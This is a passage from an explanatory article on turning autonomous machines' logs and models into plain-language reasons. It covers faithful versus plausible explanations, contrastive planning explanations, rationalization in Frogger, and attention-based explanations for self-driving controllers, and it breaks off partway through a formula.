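# Explaining the decisions of autonomous machines to non-experts: from sensor and model logs to plain reasons

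## What the machine records and what a layperson asks

An autonomous machine is a vehicle or robot whose software turns sensor readings into movement without a person commanding each step. Examples include self-driving taxis, delivery drones, inspection robots and robot vacuum cleaners. The machine keeps a log, a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, model outputs, plans, commands and errors. Engineers use the log to find faults, but a passenger thrown against a seat belt or a judge deciding who pays for an injury cannot read it. Since about 2016, researchers have looked for ways to turn these records into reasons that people without engineering training can follow. Those reasons must be accurate as well as plain, because a clear and convincing sentence can still misreport why the machine moved as it did.

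### The parts of the machine and what each one records

Most self-driving software consists of modules that work in sequence. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025), which compares the freely available systems Autoware and Apollo, gives the usual order as localization (working out where the vehicle is), perception, planning and control. Prediction sits between perception and planning. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) traces the chain backwards from control. The controller, which issues steering and braking commands, needs a path from the planner. The planner needs the vehicle's location and a forecast of how nearby objects will move. Prediction makes that forecast from each object's recent track, which comes from perception, the module that recognises objects in the sensor data. Robot vacuum cleaners work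 on the same principle.

The machine's sensors produce a lot of data. Cameras capture images, lidar measures the distance to nearby surfaces with rotating laser beams, and radar measures distance, direction and speed with radio waves. A single camera may produce between 479 megabits and 1.8 gigabits every second, according to *TURBO* (2025), a paper on sending such data to remote computers. Perception software reduces the sensor data to a list of objects. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning* describes a message format in which each object has an identifying number, a probability that it exists, a type with its own probability, a position, a motion and a shape. Prediction software then adds one or more future paths to each object. *PredictedPath*, a definition from the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), specifies a path as a list of positions, a time step between them and a confidence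 from 0.0 to 1.0.

The planner outputs a trajectory, a series of points that each have a speed and an acceleration. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* also lists an emergency-stop signal as an output, along with a "decision result" and debugging data intended for developers. The controller issues commands on a timer, as Apollo documents, and the vehicle's internal network regularly publishes the state of the chassis. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing such data with the public, gives speed, steering angle and brake state as examples. It uses "logged data" more narrowly than usual, to mean recorded events and actions, not sensor readings, and notes that safety drivers enter some of this logged data by hand.

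All of this happens several times a second. In the car that Liu and colleagues developed, camera perception runs 30 times a second, lidar perception runs 10 times, and control commands are also sent 10 times a second. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports the same lidar rate for a small rover, whose modules all run once every 100 milliseconds to match it. *A Multi-model Approach for Video Data Retrieval in Autonomous Vehicle Development* (Knapp, Moberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the logs of test cars at Zenseact, which develops driving software for Volvo Cars. One drive yields a table with up to 6,000 columns and on the order of 100 million entries, and a 30-second slice still holds about a million. To find the moments when emergency lane-keeping intervened on the left, an engineer has to write a database query of about twenty lines and know the name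 of every signal in it. The signals do not include fog or wind, which a human witness might well mention first.

### One braking event, from log to sentence

The log below is invented, but its fields resemble those that the Autoware Foundation and Apollo publish. A car is travelling at 30 km/h along a residential street when a pedestrian, half hidden by a van parked on the right, steps out. In the log, x is the distance ahead of the car in metres, y is the distance to its left in metres (negative values are to the right), v is speed in metres per second, and a is acceleration in metres per second squared. Each predicted path lists y at half-second intervals.

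```
14:32:07.100 PERCEPTION id=4417 exist=0.41 class=UNKNOWN:0.55 x=18.0 y=-2.7
14:32:07.400 PERCEPTION id=4417 exist=0.94 class=PEDESTRIAN:0.89 x=15.5 y=-2.3 v=1.4
14:32:07.420 PREDICTION id=4417 path=[-2.3,-1.6,-0.9,-0.2] conf=0.72
                                path=[-2.3,-2.1,-2.1,-2.1] conf=0.28
14:32:07.420 PREDICTION id=4409 class=TRUCK:0.96 path=[-3.2,-3.2,-3.2,-3.2] conf=0.97
14:32:07.500 PLANNER    decision=STOP obj=4417 stop_x=10.7 a=-3.5
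14:32:07.600 CONTROLLER brake_cmd a=-3.5
```

At 07.100 seconds the perception system detects a faint object but does not classify it. Three tenths of a second later it classifies the object as very probably a pedestrian, 15.5 metres ahead and moving at walking pace. The prediction system assigns a 72 per cent probability to the person walking in front of the car and 28 per cent to their stopping beside the van. The planner sets a stopping point about four metres short of the person, and the controller commands the braking. A fair plain version would be "The car braked because a person was stepping out from behind a parked van into its path." Turning the log into that sentence takes four steps, and each can go wrong.

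A person or program first has to pick out the few log entries that matter. If the invented car logged as much as Zenseact's, the half minute around the stop would hold about a million entries. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes taxi software that leaves out every object more than 50 metres away before a language model receives the scene. The model is meant to offer an explanation only if the car's action clearly conflicts with the passenger's request for a safety reason. The distance limit seems sensible in a residential street, but on a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 50 metres in under two seconds, and the same rule would discard the stationary queue that made it brake. Choosing too short a period can also remove useful evidence. If the extract began at 07.400, it would omit the faint detection at 07.100,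 and a reader would not know to ask why braking did not begin sooner.

The translator then has to turn the selected numbers into everyday concepts. Object 4417 becomes "a person", and y values that run from −2.3 towards zero become "stepping into its path". No entry corresponds to "from behind", so the translator has to work that out from the positions of two objects. The invented software has no category for vans, so a mechanical translation would report a parked truck, which is a harmless error. Other classification errors are more serious. PEDESTRIAN:0.89 is a model's output, and if the object beside the van was a tarpaulin in the wind, "a person was stepping out" would be false. "The software classified something beside the van as a person" would still accurately describe what the machine did.

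Deciding which entry was the cause is probably the hardest step. The usual test is a counterfactual, a statement of what the machine would have done if one thing had been different. For example, would the car still have braked without the pedestrian? The order of entries cannot replace that test, since the van's entry also precedes the braking. Detection of an object is not enough either. *COLA* (2023), a study of delays in self-driving software, describes designs in Apollo in which prediction and planning do not process a newly detected object for its first few frames. Liu and colleagues add that a planner typically fetches the latest data and drops what came before. The detection at 07.100 may therefore have played no part in the stop. Here the planner's line identifies the cause because it contains the object's number, but real planner output may not include one. The trajectory message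 in the Autoware Foundation's documentation has fields for position, speed, acceleration and wheel angle, but none for the object that prompted them. Without such a field, an analyst must infer the cause or rerun the software with the pedestrian deleted.

Careless wording can still make a correct analysis misleading. "The car saw a child run out" adds an age and a speed that the log doesn't contain. "The person was about to cross" leaves out the predicted 28 per cent chance that the person would not cross. "The car decided to protect the pedestrian" adds a motive, but the log contains only a stopping point.

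Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a similar step from sensor reading to reason in a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. When sensor data suggest an obstacle on the way to Waypoint B, the software converts the data into an explicit belief, "there is an obstacle". That belief triggers a change of plan, and the rover heads for Waypoint C. If the operator asks why, an explaining component can generate an answer from the stored belief and the rule against collisions. The software has already done much of the translation by then, because the part that chooses the plan works with statements a person could read. The design existed only on paper, and it limits neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. An end-to-end model is the opposite extreme. Atakishiyev (2024), in *Development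 of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes it as a system that turns raw sensor data into control commands as a single task. A car of that kind might log its camera images and its brake command with nothing readable in between.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

For the same stop, the explanation "The car braked because the parked van was about to pull out" would contradict the log, though any driver would find it credible. The log records a 97 per cent chance that the van would stay where it was and links the planner's stop to the pedestrian.

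Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They wrote about language software, but the distinction also applies to autonomous machines. The sentence about the van is plausible but unfaithful, while "Object 4417, path confidence 0.72, stop at 10.7" is faithful but explains nothing to most people.

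Both sentences about the braking are also post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate process produced them after the decision. Such explanations can be true, but Jacovi and Goldberg single out the risk from text generators that learn from explanations written by people. These generators are trained to sound right, and their training does not guarantee faithfulness. One trained on many human descriptions of traffic might well produce the sentence about the van, because people do describe vans pulling out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when a judge sees a computer's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the computer's actual reasoning. A judge given only a log would at least know that they did not understand it.

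Neither asking people whether an explanation seems good nor measuring whether it helps them can establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the program reached its answers.

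Tests of faithfulness have to work on the machine itself, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful to at least one of them. The second is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. If moving the pedestrian ten centimetres switched the stated reason from the person to the van while the braking stayed the same, the explanation would be suspect. The third, which they do not endorse, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Erasure tests rely on this assumption when they delete the supposedly decisive part and check whether the decision changes. These tests are better at exposing an unfaithful explanation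 than at confirming a faithful one. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the machine's actual process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree and judged by whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. The sentence about the person stepping out, which omits the 28 per cent and the faint early detection, is probably faithful enough for a passenger but not for an accident investigator.

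### What people want from an explanation

The computer scientist Tim Miller thought that researchers were relying too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences, mainly philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without stating the alternative. He cites an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, who tracked people's eyes as they judged whether one ball had caused another to pass through a gate. The participants' gaze followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

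A passenger in the braking car who asks "Why did it brake?" may mean "instead of driving on", which the plain sentence answers. If the passenger means "instead of steering round", the same sentence is true but doesn't answer the question, and the six entries don't provide a better answer because the planner recorded no rejected alternatives. If the passenger means "instead of braking sooner", the answer is the faint detection at 07.100. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, notes that contrastive questions like these are often easier to answer than a request for the whole cause, since the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases.

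Miller also found that explanations are selective: people pick one or two causes out of many, and their biases influence the choice. The stop had several causes besides the pedestrian. The van blocked the view, the car was moving at 30 km/h, and the perception system needed 0.3 seconds to become confident in its classification. Had the car struck the person, "a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van" and "the software took 0.3 seconds to recognise a pedestrian" could both have been faithful to the log, but they would have placed the blame differently, and whoever explained the crash could have chosen the one that suited them.

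Miller reports that people find statistical explanations less satisfying than causal ones. "The path had a confidence of 0.72" is a poor reason to give a passenger, however important the figure may be to an engineer. Explanation is also social. It is part of a conversation, and a good explainer fits it to what the listener already seems to believe.

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected more than 300 questions from seventeen people. Each participant watched six half-minute videos of drives, four of which included a crash or near-crash, and was told that a self-driving car had recorded them. Participants then typed questions into a chat window, where a researcher played the part of the car. About 24 per cent of the questions were requests for reassurance or repair after an incident ("Was anyone hurt?"), 23 per cent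 were about what the car can do and how it works, and 15.5 per cent were about its surroundings and condition. Attempts to diagnose an event and challenges to the car's decisions made up 18.5 per cent each.

People asked explicit "why not" questions much less often than "why", "what" and "how" questions. This is weak evidence against Miller, since someone who asks "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" plainly has an alternative in mind. The percentages are also not very reliable, because there were so few participants and crashes in the videos prompted their questions. Two other observations seem more reliable. People asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, and they addressed the car as a single thing. They did not know, and had no reason to care, that the answer to one question might be spread across perception, prediction and planner.

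### Who needs to know what

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE, based on the premise that no single explanation suits everyone. The standard names five audiences (users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses) and sets a separate scale of transparency for each.

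A passenger mostly wants to know what just happened and whether the ride is still safe. At level 3 of the users' scale, the draft calls for a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 for one that answers "what would you do if …?" The right answer varies even among road users. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) describes a hypothetical traffic management system that informs two people. Alice, a passenger on her way to work, gets a message that construction has made another route faster. Bob, who is driving an emergency vehicle, is shown only the quickest way through the junction on his navigation display, with no reason given.

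Operators, who supervise or direct a machine, are often in Bob's position. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment, and they suggest shorter answers under time pressure. After the invented stop, a remote supervisor might need only "stopped for pedestrian, no fault". If the same supervisor were checking a new route the day before, it would be more useful to know what the car cannot do and why.

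Bystanders have no screen and no contract with the company, and the machine may have frightened or endangered them. In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo robotaxi approached. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that, according to the child's father, the car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet (about four metres) of her. Waymo replied that the car would not have hit her. The two accounts could both be true, but Waymo's is a claim about what would have happened, and only someone with the car's planned trajectory could check it. The lower levels that P7001 sets for bystanders require a machine to identify itself as a machine and to give notice of the data it collects, neither of which would have helped the father.

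An investigator needs the log itself, in order and with reliable times. The scale for investigators in Winfield and colleagues starts at level 1 with a recording of the machine's surroundings. Level 2 adds time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, level 3 adds high-level decisions in a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing it all. In the invented log, "decision=STOP" is the kind of entry added at level 3, and "obj=4417" is the kind added at level 4. A recorder built to level 2 would keep the sensor readings and the brake command, but the investigator would have to reconstruct the link between them. Regulators now require recorders in some automated vehicles, though what a recorder must keep may not match what an investigator would want. The need is greatest in the "Molly problem", discussed by Atakishiyev, in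 which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and nobody sees it happen.

In court, jurors and judges are laypeople, as passengers are, but they have to assign responsibility. They depend on experts who interpret the investigators' findings and may also examine how the manufacturer managed quality and risk. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors demand can conflict with the simplicity ordinary users want, and a court needs both. Winfield and colleagues report that during the drafting of P7001, some doubted whether a machine should offer a ready-made explanation at all, because an explanation adds the system's own interpretation, with possible biases and errors, to the bare record. A plain sentence in evidence therefore needs the log entries behind it, so that an opposing expert can check what the explainer selected, how the numbers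 became concepts, and why one entry counts as the cause.

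## Robots that narrated their own plans, 2016 to 2019

A machine's records are easiest to put into plain language when it already works with named places and actions. If people have labelled an office robot's map with names such as "kitchen" and "7400 corridor", nobody has to translate coordinates into place names after the trip. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used such robots for the first systematic translations of robot records. They began by describing where a robot had been and later explained why it acted as it did.

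### Putting a route into words

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran mobile robots that escorted visitors to meetings and carried objects between offices. Veloso (2017) lists questions for such a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" In *Verbalization* (2016), Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso described software that turned the robot's route into English. They defined verbalization as the process by which a robot converts its experience into language, and they knew of no earlier robot that narrated its plans and sensor data this way.

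The record of a route has a start, a finish and the points where the robot turns, joined by straight stretches. Each point has coordinates, a building and a floor, and each stretch has a length and a travel time. The simplest translation lists the stretches and turns in order, such as "straight for 8.5 metres, left, straight for 24.9 metres, left". This is accurate but would not help someone who wants to know which corridor the robot used, so Rosenthal and her co-authors added three settings.

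Abstraction controls the vocabulary. Level 1 uses raw coordinates, level 2 uses angles, distances and times, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses rooms, corridors and other landmarks. Locality controls how much of the route the account covers: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark. Specificity controls the amount of detail: one statement for the whole trip, one for each floor, or one for every stretch of the route. The table shows the software's accounts of one trip, from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh, at two combinations of settings.

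| Step | Detailed account for a researcher | Short account for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | Level 4, whole route, every stretch | Level 2, seventh floor only, one statement |
| Label the route | Rooms, corridors, lift, bridge | Distances and times |
| Cut it to the chosen area | Keep everything | Drop the third floor |
| Divide it | Seven segments, one for each run of points with the same label | One segment |
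| Fill in templates | "I passed the [room]" and similar | Metres travelled, seconds taken, floor |

The robot's detailed account of its route joins seven clauses with "then", including "then I passed the kitchen, then I went through the 7400 corridor". The short account reads "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." A person wrote every template, and the software only fills in the gaps.

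Rosenthal and her co-authors tested the software on 24 random routes at all 36 combinations of settings and counted the words and numbers in the results. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, and single statements between 10 and 18. Nobody listened to the narratives, so the test showed that the settings work but not whether an office worker would find them useful.

More seriously, none of the published templates has a place for a reason. The software can answer "Which path did you take?", but its nearest answer to "Why are you late?" is the number of seconds the trip took. It also treats planned and completed routes alike, and the test narratives all came from route plans. If a robot had waited ten minutes for the lift, a narrative based on its plan would have left out the wait.

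Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalization to a humanoid robot in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. The language-model narrator in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) still offers adjustable detail, with alert, info and debug modes. *WHY* (Korpan, 2017) went further towards giving reasons, with an indoor robot navigator whose explanations draw on its own qualitative reasoning about where to go.

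### Summarising a robot's behaviour as a rule

Someone who works beside a robot every day may care more about what it usually does than about one trip. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions such as "When do you do X?" by describing the robot's policy, which maps each situation to an action. It does this regardless of how the controller stores the policy.

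The system first samples the policy, collecting many situations and the action the robot took in each. It then labels every situation with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements that a person has written in advance. Each predicate has a test the software can run and a phrase it can print. The labels and actions form a truth table, which the system reduces through logical minimisation to the smallest rule that still fits. It then uses the phrases to write that rule as a sentence.

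Suppose a delivery robot sometimes stops and waits, and its programmers have written three predicates. This table is invented.

| A person is near | At a doorway | Carrying a load | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

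A literal answer to "When do you wait?" would list three situations with three conditions each. Minimisation removes the conditions that make no difference. When a person is near and the robot is at a doorway, it waits with or without a load, so this reduces to "person near and at a doorway". When a person is near and the robot is carrying a load, it waits whether or not it is at a doorway, so this reduces to "person near and carrying a load". No other condition can be removed, and the resulting sentence is "I wait when a person is near and I am either at a doorway or carrying a load."

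That sentence matches the table exactly, but the table may describe the robot poorly. If the robot also waits on wet floors and nobody wrote a predicate for wet floors, two situations with identical labels will lead to different actions, and no rule built from these three predicates can fit both. Situations missing from the sample are harder to notice. Suppose the robot had never met a person at a doorway while carrying a load. Circuit designers usually fill a missing row with whichever value gives the shorter rule. Doing that here would produce the same sentence, but it would now cover a situation nobody had observed.

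Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on controllers that used hand-written conditional logic, a table of actions learned by trial and error, or a deep neural network. The system works with all three because it needs only situations and actions, not the controller's inner workings. For the same reason, its rules describe a pattern and may miss the cause. The invented robot, for example, might be responding to people's shadows rather than to the people themselves. A pattern can still reveal a fault, and Hayes and Shah present fault diagnosis by non-experts as one of the system's uses. If the summary were "I wait when no person is near", a warehouse worker would know that something was wrong.

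### Answering "why this and not that?" with a second plan

Many robots choose their actions with a symbolic planner. The planner uses a model, written by people, that lists the available actions, what each requires and changes, how long each takes, the starting situation and the goal. In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni argued that such planners are good candidates for explanation because users can understand the model without knowing how the planner searches. They also warned against empty answers such as "Because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of almost any action in a plan. They suggested that a person who asks "Why did you do that?" about a short plan usually has an alternative in mind, and that a useful answer shows what that alternative would have led to.

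In 2019, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues, in *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, gave exact procedures for seven types of question of this kind. In each case, the software adds the user's alternative to the model as a constraint, the same planner solves the altered problem, and the user compares the two plans. To forbid an action, the software adds the fact "this action has not happened" to the starting situation, makes the action delete that fact, and requires the fact to be true at the end, so any plan that uses the action fails. To demand an action, the software adds a goal. Magazzeni (2019) gives the example "Why didn't kenny recharge the battery at wp4?", for which the software adds "charged at waypoint 4" to the goals of a robot named Kenny.

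Kenny also appears in an example from Krarup and colleagues. The robot starts at waypoint 0 and has to visit waypoints 1 to 5, and some of the paths are one-way. Its plan goes from waypoint 2 to 1 and straight back, which looks wasteful. The user asks why the robot moves from 1 to 2, and the planner runs again with that move forbidden.

| Plan | Route | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 1, 2, 5, 3, 5, 0, 4 | 19.80 |
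| Without the move from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 20.81 |

The robot doubles back because the route the planner found without that move takes 1.01 time units longer. The user might also ask why the robot goes from waypoint 2 to 5 rather than to 4, since it has to visit 4 anyway. If the robot goes to 4 next, the planner finds no way to finish, because no path leads out of that waypoint.

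The method provides an alternative to compare with the chosen action, which the invented braking log lacked. A symbolic planner can produce this alternative on request if someone has saved the planner, its model and a record of the situation when the action was chosen. Later researchers answered similar questions about cars by simulating altered traffic.

Comparing how long two plans take can still leave out the reason for a choice. Fox and colleagues describe a plan for two rovers in which Rover0 takes a rock sample and Rover1 does everything else, in 53 time units. If Rover1 has to take the sample too, the plan takes 63. A user might ask why Rover1 does everything in this second plan. When the planner had to include Rover0, it added a pointless drive, and when Rover0's actions had to be useful, it found no plan. None of this replanning produced the reason, which was in the problem specification.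 Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries the right camera for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only job Rover0 can do.

The 2019 paper left evaluation to future work. Two years later, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) reported several tests in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They showed fifteen people plans from three familiar settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They classed 151 as contrastive and answerable by their method. That count probably overstates how often people have a definite alternative in mind, because 75 of the questions only contrasted using an action with not using it. The questions also came from people who knew the planning model well. Participants in the driving-video study by Molaei and colleagues lacked that knowledge and asked a much wider range of questions.

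The researchers next tested whether answers arrive in time, using 840 altered problems generated from random questions and usually allowing three minutes for each. The median delay was under four seconds for every original problem, but the planner failed to solve 86 of the altered ones within the limit. Such a failure does not prove that the user's alternative is impossible, so an honest answer would be "I found no such plan in three minutes."

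Some of the random alternatives were better than the original plan, and one cut 84.83 time units from a plan of about 256. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, had already pointed out that planners can't be expected to find optimal plans when a problem involves times and quantities. When an alternative is better, the faithful answer to "Why didn't you do it my way?" is that the planner missed a better plan. An explainer that assumes the original was better would produce a rationalization, a justification that ignores how the machine reached its choice.

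Twenty volunteers used the software to understand a warehouse plan. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted. Their median response to statements that the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree", compared with "neutral" for the other ten, who saw the plans without this help. Eighteen of the twenty were engineers, software developers, students or academics, so the study provides little evidence about laypeople. It also measured satisfaction, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue cannot establish faithfulness. Some participants wanted more than a comparison, and one asked for "the logic behind the reason" for an action, which the rover example failed to provide.

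### True of the plan, but not always of the world

Unlike a free-running text generator, a correctly built template cannot mention a kitchen that is not on the recorded route. Plan comparisons offer a similar guarantee. The software that Krarup and colleagues tested in 2021 uses a separate validation program to check each alternative plan against the original model before the user sees it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020), a survey, calls model-based systems "arguably better suited" to explanation than learned ones. However, their explanations are often harder to read. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) observe that narratives from symbolic records are mostly truthful but too wordy and complex for many users, and they use a language model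 to rewrite them.

The guarantee covers the plan and the model behind it, and either can be wrong about the world. If the office robot mistakes one corridor for another, its narrative will be fluent but name the wrong corridor. In the braking example, a planner rerun without the stop would predict a collision with object 4417 whether the object was a pedestrian or a tarpaulin. The comparison would correctly explain the planner's choice but would not reveal a perception error.

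Software can catch some of these errors by checking the plan against new observations. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater inspection robot whose software lists the facts its plan depends on. At time 215, the robot observed that two waypoints were not connected, although a step planned for time 401 relied on that connection. The software could identify which fact had changed and which later step would fail before the robot reached it. The check works only if the sensors detect the change and the model can represent it. For example, a model with no term for murkiness cannot represent water that is too murky for inspection, so the check would miss that problem.

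People who ask questions face the same limit on vocabulary. Krarup and colleagues' method requires the user and the planner to share the names of actions and objects, and in their software the user builds each question from a fixed set of forms. No form directly matches "Why did the pallet take so long?", so the user has to ask a series of narrower questions. Krarup and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations cannot cover how the planner searched. The second plan shows what would have followed from the alternative, but the planner may never have evaluated that alternative when it made the original decision.

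Researchers have since extended contrastive explanation to other kinds of planner. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) addresses why a robot follows one trajectory rather than another, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change. All of these methods still need a planner. An end-to-end model has no list of actions that a user could remove one from, and no labelled route to fill a template. Of the methods from 2016 to 2019, only Hayes and Shah's could apply to it. Someone would first have to write the predicates, and a separate program would have to decide from the camera images whether "a person is near" was true.

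## Written reasons for neural network controllers, 2017 to 2019

A neural network controller combines the numbers in a camera image with many learned weights and outputs a steering angle. An engineer could record every step of that calculation and find no entry for "pedestrian" or "stop". Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried training a second network to write reasons for the controller's decisions, using sentences that people had written. They disagreed about how closely the explanations had to match the way the software worked.

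### Reasons borrowed from human players

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed that software should explain an action "as if a human had performed the behavior", without trying to follow its own workings. They argued that people do not always have conscious access to their own reasons and may invent a plausible account when pressed, yet listeners still accept such accounts as some insight into the speaker's mind. They expected laypeople to find similar sentences from a machine easy to understand, and to feel more confidence and rapport. They also expected the sentences to arrive fast enough for people and machines to work together in real time. Anyone who needed a more accurate account would have to get it by other means.

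The analogy with people is limited. When a friend guesses at their own motives, a listener can check the guess against experience of being human, but this check may fail for a program because it may choose its moves in a way no person would. The paper notes that common learning algorithms do not learn to play its test game as people do.

That game was *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for which remark suits which situation, so that every test case would have a known right answer. They then used the grammar to generate training sentences for an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation. The encoder turns the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards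 into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from that list word by word.

On situations held back from training, the network's sentence matched the right rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the map's most common rule would have been right at most 20 per cent of the time. The network had clearly learned which human remark fits which situation. But its input contained nothing about how the player chose the move, so the network would have produced the same sentence for two programs that made the same move for opposite reasons.

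Fifty-three people watched three robots do the same task in a version of the game with new graphics. One robot gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. More participants ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction than either of the others. One participant liked being shown "what it's doing and why", although the method does not look for the robot's actual reasons.

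Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with over 2,000 real explanations from sixty players. Their game-playing program used a table of learned values instead of a neural network, but such a table doesn't provide readable reasons either. The program played well with only a limited view of the board. The researchers built two text generators, one that received the 7 by 7 squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. When 65 people compared the results, 48 said the whole-board sentences gave them more confidence in the program, while 15 chose the 7 by 7 version. They also preferred the whole-board sentences for explaining mistakes.

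This preference is worrying, because a whole-board sentence can cite a log far across the board that a program with a limited view never received as input. One participant wanted such sentences after a failure because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning", but the program would not have reasoned that way. The moves in the study came from human players, so the ratings show that the sentences suit human play, not that they explain a machine. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later look back at the project, calls the aim of the first phase an "existence proof" that generating rationales was technically feasible, which seems fair.

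### Finding the image regions that affect steering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, examined the controller's internal calculations instead. Their network learned to steer from about 16 hours of recorded human driving. It divides each camera image into a grid of 200 regions and uses a mechanism called attention to give each region a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. It then multiplies each region's features by its weight before calculating the steering. Displayed as colours over the image, the weights form a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image said to have mattered most to a model's output.

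A high weight does not prove that a region mattered. Kim and Canny give the example of bushes in a part of the image where road signs often stand. The attention mechanism has to pass that region on in case it contains a sign, and the later layers may then find nothing useful in it. So they added a test, which they called causal filtering:

1. Scatter 500 points over the image, with more points where the weights are higher.
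2. Group neighbouring points into clusters, or "blobs".
3. Black out the pixels of one blob and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob on the map if the steering prediction gets worse, and remove it if not.

On two of the three datasets, 62 and 58 per cent of the highlighted patches were spurious. Without the filter, these patches would have misled anyone who took them for causes.

This is the counterfactual test from the braking example, applied to pixels. It removes only one blob at a time, so if the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car straight, removing either changes nothing and both look irrelevant. The test thus relies on the independence assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse. A black patch is also unusual on a road, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself.

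### A text generator tied to the controller

A filtered map shows which pixels influenced a decision, but not why. A highlighted traffic light could mean that the light was red, or that it had just turned green. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) aimed to add written explanations. They believed theirs was the first attempt to justify a real-time neural controller's decisions with both attention and language.

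Their controller takes the four latest camera frames and measurements such as the car's speed. It weights the regions of the image much as Kim and Canny's did, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. A second network, the text generator, receives a stretch of video and the controller's two outputs, and writes a description and a reason, such as "The car is driving forward" and "because there are no other cars in its lane". The researchers trained the controller first and then froze it, so training the text generator could not alter the driving.

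They built three versions of the generator, which differ in how they use the controller's attention:

- With strong alignment, the generator has no spatial attention of its own. It works from the image features as the controller has already weighted them.
- With weak alignment, the generator computes its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
- The rationalization version computes its own weights with no penalty. It still receives the acceleration and change of course, but nothing ties it to the regions the controller used.

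The penalty in weak alignment is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If c is the controller's weight on a region and g is the generator's, then

```
penalty = λ × sum over all frames and regions of  c × (log c − log g)
```

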